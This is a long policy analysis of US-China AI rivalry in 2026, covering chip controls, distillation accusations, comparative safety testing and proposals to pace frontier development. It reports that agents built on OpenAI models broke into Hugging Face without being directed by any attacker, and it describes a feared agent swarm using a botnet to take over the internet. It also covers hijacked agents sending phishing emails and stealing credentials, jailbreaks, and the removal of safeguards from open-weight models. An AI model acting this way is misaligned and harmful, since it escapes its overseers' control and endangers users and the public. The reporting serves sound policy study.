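A system of 750 chips is less than a tenth the size of one that could have trained a GPT-4-class model, so the rule restricts a lot of computing that has nothing to do with frontier models. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but a government concerned only with frontier models could have set the threshold much higher, especially since the rule adds together linked data centres that share their work.

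The department said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. Its timing had little to do with any new finding about AI safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Rush Doshi, who handled China policy at Biden's National Security Council, said the controversy had driven the rule.

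The Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than Commerce, directed the drafting. Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to act against Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*.

A court may have to decide whether the rule is lawful. The department used to advise that selling computing time was not an export, and it had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it has not become law, and the law firm WilmerHale questions whether the department can do everything in the rule without it.

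### Do chip controls make AI safer?

Supporters of the chip controls argue that if Chinese laboratories cannot train the most capable models, fewer organisations in the world can build a dangerous one, and an American developer can test its own for longer without losing its lead. The best example is probably the restricted release of Mythos, which would have been a much less useful precaution if a Chinese equivalent had been weeks away.

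The evidence supports the first step of this argument fairly well. Liang's complaint to investors, if genuine, shows that one of China's best laboratories could not get the chips it wanted, and Chinese companies would have had little reason to rent so much capacity in Southeast Asia if they had had enough at home. The second step is weaker, because no federal law requires an American developer to use its lead for testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face even though the United States was ahead and the controls were in force.

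Critics say that the controls have pushed China to make its own chips. Nvidia once had about 95 per cent of China's market for advanced chips. The research firm TrendForce expects foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026, with Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies taking nearly all the rest, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Both governments have kept American chips out of this market, so these shares do not show that Chinese chips are as good, and DeepSeek's experience suggests that they are worse for training.

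Selling China more chips probably wouldn't reverse the trend now either. Huang had long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors. But when Washington offered H200 chips, Beijing turned most of them away. The controls may have given China a reason to build its own chip industry, but it now seems determined to do so whatever Washington sells.

The controls have added to the distrust. Guo Jiakun called the November rule "a typical act of economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press, in an article the Los Angeles Times carried, that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. A Chinese official who thinks this way will look for a chokepoint in any American safety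 proposal.

The two sides have still been able to cooperate despite their distrust. The Chinese side had raised chip controls in Geneva in 2024, but the controls were not on the agenda when Bessent and He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September 2026, according to the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Looser controls were reportedly among Xi's main requests that month, but neither government mentioned them in its account of the summit. The two sides still agreed on the AI Dialogue and the incident channel.

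Kyle Chan, a specialist in Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, thinks Beijing has grown more confident about making its own chips. Paul Triolo suggests instead that neither government could risk being seen making concessions, because powerful groups in Washington want tighter controls and powerful groups in Beijing want self-reliance. The Korea Times reports both explanations, and both are plausible.

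Leaving chips out made the talks easier to start but probably limits what they can achieve. China has little reason to accept a burdensome safety measure if the United States will not discuss the concession China has most often asked for. The arrangement also leaves Washington free to tighten the controls while the talks go on. Washington released the November rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, when officials also expected to hold the first round of the AI Dialogue. China's commerce ministry said the rule violated the two leaders' understandings.

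### How copying a model works

Chip controls limit what a laboratory can train by itself, and distillation offers a partial way around them. The laboratory sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also ask the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step, invent practice tasks, or grade the weaker model's work. The laboratory never sees the stronger model's weights, but its own model can acquire many of the same skills without the cost of developing them from scratch.

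Developers often use distillation legitimately, usually to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when rivals distill their models without permission, and Anthropic argues that this is dangerous as well as unfair.

Copying a model is dangerous because its safeguards do not automatically come with its skills. Some safeguards are separate filters, which stay on the original developer's computers. Others are behaviors trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a weapon. If the copier asks only about programming, it collects thousands of good programming answers and hardly any refusals. The resulting model may be useful to a hacker even if the original never answered a question about hacking.

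A developer that distills a model can add its own safeguards, so the copy is not necessarily unsafe. This does not settle whether Chinese developers add adequate safeguards.

### The accusations, February to September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the laboratories allegedly used resellers, who spread the requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed.

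| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | How Anthropic says it identified the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Data attached to the requests led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Programming, data analysis, vision, and use of tools and computers | The data matched the public profiles of senior staff |
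| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and use of tools | The data and infrastructure pointed to the company, and the timing matched its product plans |

Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the campaign's accounts moved nearly half their traffic to it within 24 hours.

The accusation is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic published only totals, a description of its methods and one approximate example of a prompt, not the underlying records. Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports chip controls. It argued that the companies' rapid progress was not evidence against the controls because much of it came from American models. The published numbers give little support to that argument in DeepSeek's case, since the company accounted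 for less than 1 per cent of the exchanges. Fortune (2026) reported a debate over how to distinguish theft from normal industry practice.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April. Michael Kratsios, head of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, as quoted in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios blamed foreign entities "principally based in China", according to PBS (2026). TechRadar (2026) reported that the State Department then named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter abroad.

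Kratsios based the memo on information that he said the government held, and he added little that the public could examine. The best outside support came from executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, who told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that they had detected such activity from China, according to ASIS International. Kratsios also went further on safety than Anthropic, which had written that copied models were "unlikely to retain" the original safeguards. He wrote that distillation let foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols". The published evidence does not show that anyone removed safeguards on purpose rather than losing them through indifference.

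In the summer of 2026 Kratsios accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. He described a "sophisticated" system for getting around Anthropic's restrictions but gave no data that others could test. Fable 5 was new and had been offline for much of June, so Moonshot would have had a few weeks with it at most. MiniMax's quick switch between Claude models suggests that a well-prepared laboratory could collect a lot of data in that time, perhaps enough to improve a model late in its training. But Fable is very unlikely to have been the main source of K3's abilities.

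The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made the fullest accusation on 8 September. They named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report, and said that all six had been extracting capabilities since at least late 2024. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of using four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini and one of Grok. They also accused Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

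US agencies have given the government's most detailed public account of Chinese distillation of AI models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies listed the models each company had used, the skills it wanted and the ways it hid its requests. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that they also wrote that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. CyberScoop reports that the agencies thought China's leaders tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

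Anthropic and the three agencies agree on the general picture, and their accounts are specific enough that the basic accusation is probably true. But the agencies may have relied partly on information from the same American companies, so the two accounts are not fully independent. The agencies also make a larger claim, that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. That claim needs other evidence, because request counts show that a company collected answers but not how much those answers improved its model.

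### Groundless, common or both?

China's commerce ministry dismissed the September accusations as groundless and added that many AI companies use distillation. Earlier in the year, the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied the charge and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. Scholars at Fudan University see the April memo as the start of a new round of technology controls, driven by American unease about China's open-source models.

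The ministry is right that the technique is common, as both Anthropic and the US agencies say. But that does not answer the complaint about false accounts and hidden requests, and a company doing something generally accepted would have had less need for them. Chinese companies could reply that they had no honest way to buy Claude because Anthropic would not sell it to them, which explains the deception but does not justify it.

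The American companies are in an awkward position too, because they object when others train on their models' output. Artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission, as CyberScoop points out. The cases are not identical, since a rival who copies a model's answers is building a direct substitute for it. Still, Chinese readers understandably find the outrage selective.

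Permission also matters less to safety than the American accusations suggest. A copy without safeguards would be just as dangerous if the original developer had consented to it, and an unauthorised copy with good safeguards would be mainly a commercial wrong. A policy aimed at the danger would focus on how developers test and protect the models they release, but the US government has focused on stopping the copying, which protects the American lead. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) recommends that the government also address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

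### Sanctions and countermeasures

American politicians have threatened sanctions over distillation. On 22 April, the day before Kratsios sent his memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would require the government to assess distillation attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. Uren doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories. By September, Beijing had promised to retaliate if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies.

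The sanctions that the State Department announced on 19 October concern a different offence, the copying of Google's AI trade secrets. Ding Linwei, a software engineer at the company, copied more than 2,000 pages of them to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese companies. A court convicted him in January and sentenced him in September to a year in prison. The State Department sanctioned his start-up, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, along with the venture firm MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates, which the department said had given Zhisuan its first funding. MiraclePlus denies having invested, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

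Ding took confidential files from his employer, whereas distillation uses answers that a model gives to anyone with an account. The government had to prove its case against Ding in court. It has not proved the distillation charges in court, and the companies it sanctioned in October did not include any of the six in the September advisory.

China's response to the November chip rule was angry but cautious. In a statement on 17 November, the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures "if the US persists" and asked for consultation, The Straits Times reported in *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Two days later Xi received Trump warmly in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of their meeting did not mention chips. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing saw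 Trump as its best hope of stopping further controls.

The calm ended on 30 November, when China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their parts. It cited national security and applied the controls to every country, so they were not openly a reply to the chip rule. Hours later, three US government departments warned American companies that doing business in China had become riskier because new Chinese rules could penalize companies for obeying American sanctions and export controls, according to WPXI.

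The commerce ministry answered on 1 December that these laws were defensive and that American restrictions were the real risk to business. It said the remote-access rule was meant to suppress China's AI industry and that Washington had imposed the trade-secrets sanctions "without any factual basis" (Global Times, 2026). The claim about the sanctions is hard to accept after Ding's conviction, although MiraclePlus's role is still disputed. Also on 1 December, China began requiring companies to report foreign investments in advance so officials could check them for security risks.

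Beijing has held back its strongest weapon, its control over the rare earth metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Using it would probably end the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. Triolo expects China to use it anyway if the United States adds major new controls. The most likely trigger is the Match Act, which would press Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their sales of chipmaking equipment to China as tightly as the United States does. The Senate has included the act in its version of the annual defence bill.

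## Are Chinese models less safe than American ones?

In most published tests, Chinese models refuse fewer dangerous requests than leading American ones, although at least one Chinese model tested in 2026 looked much better than DeepSeek's models had a year earlier. The best American models are much better at hacking than Chinese ones, so they could do more damage if someone got past their safeguards. Scott Bessent's claim in November 2026 that every AI-based attack comes from a Chinese model is wrong.

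### The French refrigerators

In October 2026 hackers got into the internet-connected controllers of refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets and the public blood bank, and defrosted the refrigerators until their contents spoiled. France's foreign minister blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guard. On 12 November Bessent told the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that the Iranians had used "a Chinese model" and that such models are dangerous because they lack guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. The following week he told CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

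Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* (2026) points out that Bessent did not identify the model. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, complained in Global Times' *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. The complaint is fair, although a state newspaper has an obvious interest in publishing it. The Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, linked the attack to a cyber unit of the Guard because the hackers used Persian and internet addresses traceable to Iran. According to World Journal, she said they started endless defrost cycles through a web interface and switched off the temperature alarms. That account does not mention AI, and people could have done all of this without it. Bessent may have seen intelligence that he could not publish, but outsiders cannot check.

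His broader claim is easier to test. Anthropic disclosed in September that foreign actors, some in Iran, had used Claude for cyber operations. American models also carried out the Hugging Face break-in, although no attacker had directed them.

Nobody knows which country's models attackers use most. Anthropic can spot and report misuse of Claude, but nobody monitors a downloaded open-weight model. Investigators who find the damage may never learn which model the attacker used, if any. The known cases therefore probably understate how often attackers use open-weight models, many of which are Chinese. Bessent has not shown that Chinese models are common in attacks, though he could be right.

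Chinese officials rejected the accusation before he made it. When Reuters asked on 8 October about the risk of hackers using Chinese AI, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China opposed both cyberattacks and spreading false information for political ends, Báo Mới reports. China's state security ministry treated the French attack as a warning to Chinese businesses, advising them to use strong passwords and switch off unneeded remote access.

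### What the safety tests found

The starkest numbers come from a study CAISI published in September 2025, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. Testers sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, and the American models with 8 per cent.

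CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. Unlike a failure to refuse malicious requests, which endangers other people, this weakness mainly endangers the model's users.

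CAISI is not a neutral tester, since its parent department runs the controls on chip exports and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the study as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". But a gap between 94 and 8 per cent is too large to dismiss as spin, and CAISI has since published results favourable to a Chinese developer.

That developer is Z.ai, whose new model refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI's attempts to hijack the model with the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks all failed. When CAISI tried attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

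GLM-5.2 was less likely to refuse when a request did not sound malicious. CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved writing exploits, and it refused none of them. Defenders also write exploits to find out whether a flaw matters, so refusing would not always have been right. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the study, which included DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. CAISI measured how fully the models answered these questions but did not check whether the answers were correct.

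On 23 July CAISI and Britain's AISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of Moonshot's newest model. Britain has less to gain than the United States from showing that Chinese models are bad. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack a simulated network, but it was much worse at both than the best American models.

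| What the testers measured | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak (CAISI, 2025) | DeepSeek R1-0528: 94% | 8% |
| Average progress through The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack (AISI and CAISI, 2026) | Kimi K3: step 17; GLM-5.2: step 11 | Most capable models: step 28.5 |
| Complete takeovers of that network (AISI and CAISI, 2026) | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 attempts | Two best models: 6 and 7 of 10 attempts |
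| Exploits that let an attacker run any code, out of 41 tasks (AISI and CAISI, 2026) | Kimi K3: 0 | Most capable models: 20 on average |

In the 2026 tests in the table, the American models ran without the extra safeguards in their public versions, so the results measure what the models can do, not which requests they would refuse. Without those safeguards, an American model would be more useful to a criminal than Kimi K3, but few criminals can get one in that state.

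Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights after the test, TechInformed reports. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes expensive hardware, but a government or a well-funded gang could afford it. By the end of July, anyone with the hardware could download and run a model that sometimes managed the attack Mythos had been the first to complete in April.

### Training, filters and open weights

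American models may refuse more because their developers trained them better, or because a separate filter blocks the request. CAISI's comparison with GLM-5.2 does not separate these two causes. CAISI tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models as the public gets them, including any filters. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers with no filters added, as a company that downloaded them might. This realistically compares what someone trying to misuse the models would face, but it exaggerates any difference in training. CAISI did not test Z.ai's own online service, which might have given different results.

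CAISI could fairly easily separate the effect of filters from that of safety training. To measure hacking ability, it used versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that had their filters off but kept their safety training. If it published how often those versions refuse malicious requests, readers could see how much of the gap comes from training.

The best available substitute is gpt-oss, the American open-weight model in the 2025 study. CAISI's summary gives no separate score for it, but TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* puts the American models' compliance with harmful requests at 5 to 12 per cent. If that range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can refuse nearly as reliably as a closed one, and DeepSeek's poor result came mostly from weaker training. GLM-5.2's refusals suggest that Chinese developers can fix this when they try.

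Better training would not fix the problem with open weights, though, because users can remove the refusals from American and Chinese models alike. CAISI therefore describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the models are to misuse. Trained refusals still stop careless or unskilled people, but they would hardly stop a military hacking unit, which could remove them from gpt-oss as well as from GLM-5.2.

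Bessent's phrase about missing guardrails is therefore wrong for GLM-5.2 as Z.ai released it, though a skilled attacker can remove the guardrails from almost any open-weight model.

None of these tests measured loss of control. The worst known incidents, such as the Hugging Face break-in, involve American models, perhaps because those models are more capable and perhaps because American companies and journalists disclose more. These incidents give no reason to think that American models are safer in this respect.

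### Who publishes tests, and who gets tested

Chinese developers publish much less about safety than American ones. According to CAISI, Z.ai released no results of its own on GLM-5.2's hacking ability, its resistance to hijacking or its refusals. A former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department writes in Just Security that American developers test rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers do neither. This is somewhat generous to the American developers, and the claim that Chinese developers don't test rigorously is hard to prove, since a company may run tests, including those that Chinese law requires, without publishing them.

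Outside testers have contributed to the imbalance. According to the same article, AISI's published evaluations covered only American systems until 2026, and Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get its own assessment. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results "languish[ed]" inside the government. When CAISI (2026) later evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, it published findings on ability and cost but none on safeguards, so the safety of DeepSeek's newest model has had less public scrutiny than that of its 2025 models.

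The author is a partisan critic. In a version of the article published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, the author wants the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers as well as test their models (CNAS, 2026). More testing would be useful even to people who disagree with that aim, including Chinese regulators.

Chinese researchers have found problems too. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, published ratings of 15 models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and two from DeepSeek. It rated nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The other two presumably did worse.

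The institute had no motive to help Washington, so its ratings are good evidence that the weaknesses are real. But it answers to the government and needs Chinese companies to take part in its tests. Most of the results it reports are anonymous, so a buyer cannot use them to choose a model. The ratings also don't show how Chinese models compare with American ones, because all 15 models were Chinese.

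### American companies that choose Chinese models

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives published a report on 20 November 2026 about American companies' use of Chinese models, after a seven-month investigation by their committees. Andrew Garbarino chairs the homeland security committee and John Moolenaar the select committee on China. They made 12 recommendations, including that Congress ban the models from federal systems and contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Federal civilian agencies had already barred DeepSeek.

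The committees examined three companies. Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, built its own model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. OrissaPOST's *Congressional committees probe DoorDash's use of Chinese AI model* reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, gave the harder parts of its code review to an American model and the simpler parts to Kimi K2.6. DoorDash said this worked better and cost less than its earlier system.

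The chairmen found a lot of evidence that Chinese models are popular, but much less that they have harmed their users. Moolenaar had claimed in April that the models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities" (Jones, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, 2026). Uren found the finished report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks (*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, 2026). The report warns that ordinary security tests might miss problems in a Chinese model. Uren replies that this is true of any AI system, and that sensible companies plan for it. DoorDash, for example, treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted.

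Anysphere told the committees that it might phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. That sounds more like Anysphere was worried about future bans than that it had found a flaw in the models. SpaceX, which bought Anysphere in August, also develops its own models.

Price is a large part of the appeal of Chinese models. The committees found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a short piece of text). That figure overstates the saving for many buyers, because models differ in ability and in how many tokens they use. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, DeepSeek ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

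Companies also want to adapt models to their own data, and open weights let them do so without sending that data to anyone. An American company that runs Qwen on its own servers sends nothing to Alibaba, whereas one that uses a closed model has to trust the developer with its information. The White House has cited this security advantage in arguing for open models, Quartz notes. Open weights can also help defenders, as they did when Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to respond to the July break-in.

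Supporters of open models in China also argue that openness gives more people access to AI, since a country that cannot afford to train a frontier model can download one. *Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, argues that the open strategy also strengthens China's industrial dominance. It points out that most "open" models come without their training data or code. Users can therefore test how such a model behaves, but they cannot inspect how its developer made it.

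A ban on federal use would protect government systems from hidden flaws, if there are any, and reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers. But attackers, such as Iranian hackers, could keep using Chinese models even after the Pentagon's contractors had stopped. The models are already widespread. They made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have produced more than 200,000 adaptations of Qwen alone, according to Just Security.

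The committees' most constructive proposal was a national programme to build competitive American open-weight models, with public computing power and shared testing facilities. Uren thinks this is a great idea because he sees losing the market to cheap Chinese models as the bigger danger. American open-weight models would free companies from Chinese censorship and worries about Beijing's influence, and good safety training could make them harder to misuse casually. But attackers could download them too, and more capable models would be more useful for hacking.

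## Would either country slow down?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI development. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Trump rejected it and Beijing attacked its terms. The United States could probably slow down a little alone and stay ahead, but it could not gain the year or two that Amodei hoped for unless Chinese progress also slowed. Chinese progress might slow even without an agreement, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

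### Amodei's September essay

At the end of July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking Washington to support international work on pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter did not say how pacing would work.

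In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He changed his mind for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it had begun to help build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable but equally misbehaving swarm of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

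He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with their governments' help, because competition law may forbid such agreements. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

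Amodei wrote that in the second step, democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wanted the largest possible lead, and asked for continued chip controls and measures against distillation and model theft.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons for fearing a Chinese lead: Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, and if they did not, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard reasonably objects that drones also require factories, minerals and energy, so a better model is not enough for military dominance. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of assuming, whenever the subject is China, that AI will obey governments. This is unfair, because loss of control in China is the first danger Amodei lists.

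### The replies

Within two days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported the call. Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

Trump replied that "whoever wins AI, wins". Altman tried flattery. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes him as writing, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho." Trump was not persuaded and called the fear of AI a hoax.

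China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked countries to develop AI in an "open and inclusive" way, NDTV Profit reported. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that would preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of global AI governance.

Beijing had grounds for this. Under Amodei's second step, American companies would slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed, while Washington tried to keep China behind. The New Indian Express counted three paragraphs on chips in the essay and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Still, these replies criticized the conditions without addressing whether AI was improving too fast. A few weeks earlier, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster had asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological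 competition", according to the Center for American Progress. That request suggests Beijing had not ruled out every limit.

### From principles to a plan

In November, Amodei (2026) gave more specifics in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines an American law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

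He also backed three bills to tighten chip controls, including the Match Act. The blogger thezvi supports much of the plan in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but doubts that audits and risk reports would restrain a company determined to evade them. The blogger adds that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

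The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, wanted the two governments to discuss pacing together. In a plan written before the September talks, it proposed that they:

- set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety problems;
- define the kind of security threat that would justify slowing down;
- form a working group on pacing and set the date of its next meeting;
- declare that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public;
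- have Trump and Xi issue a joint statement on loss of control.

The think tank argues that Beijing has a selfish reason to take part, because an AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's rule. Chinese leaders probably expect such a system to come from an American laboratory that is rushing, so they should want to know what Washington is doing to prevent it.

None of the five items would slow anybody down. The definition would probably be the most useful, since without one each government could call the other's best model a threat whenever it liked. Publishing safety research would be easier. The think tank says the United States might gain even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the methods into widely downloaded open-weight models. But methods that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it a better product, so companies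 may not want to publish them all.

### How much slowing can the lead pay for?

If the United States leads by L months and its developers work at a fraction s of full speed for T months, they make sT months' worth of progress. China, keeping its usual pace, makes T months' worth, so the American lead shrinks to L − (1 − s)T months. At half speed, a six-month lead would be gone after a year, because 6 − ½ × 12 = 0.

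The result depends heavily on the size of the lead, and published estimates differ. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public American ones in early December. Epoch AI finds an average gap of about seven months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article suggests adding two months, because OpenAI and Anthropic often delay releasing their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

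| Estimated American lead | Gone after a complete stop of | Gone at half speed after | Gone at three-quarters speed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| 7 months (Epoch AI) | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 9 months (ChinaTalk, with unreleased models) | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Both figures could be right, because Raschka's describes a single moment and Epoch AI's is an average. The average is the safer basis for a policy that would last years.

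The same formula shows a problem with Amodei's September essay. A slowdown delays American progress by (1 − s)T months and shortens the lead by the same amount, so each extra month for safety work takes a month off the lead. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but on these estimates the United States has three to nine months of lead to give up. By his own rule, it cannot gain a year or two on its own if China keeps its pace.

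His November proposal would shorten the lead much less. If all progress stopped during a wait of 60 to 90 days, each wait would take two or three months off the lead. A seven-month lead would last through three short waits or two long ones, while Raschka's three-month lead would be gone after one long wait. But a developer that couldn't yet use its newest model for research would still have its staff and older models. If it kept working at half speed, each wait would shorten the lead by only one to one and a half months. With two waits a year, a seven-month lead would last between two and three and a half years.

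### Why China might slow down too

ChinaTalk questions the assumption that China would keep its pace if the United States slowed down. It compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind another to reduce wind resistance. Chinese developers train on American models' answers, buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that American companies have shown to work.

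The article relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American laboratories have roughly 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give them a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months, leaving a gap close to the one Epoch AI measures.

If that is right, a slower American industry would give China less to follow. Suppose that American developers worked at half speed for a year and Chinese progress fell to three-quarters of its usual pace. A seven-month lead would then shrink to four months, instead of the one month that would remain if China didn't slow down. Delaying releases might not shrink the lead, because Chinese developers would wait just as long for new models to learn from.

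Limits on computing power might also set American companies back less than it seems. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American companies could then give up half their computing power and lose about three months. This assumes that the relationship the institute describes between computing power and progress holds, which is far from certain once AI does much of the research.

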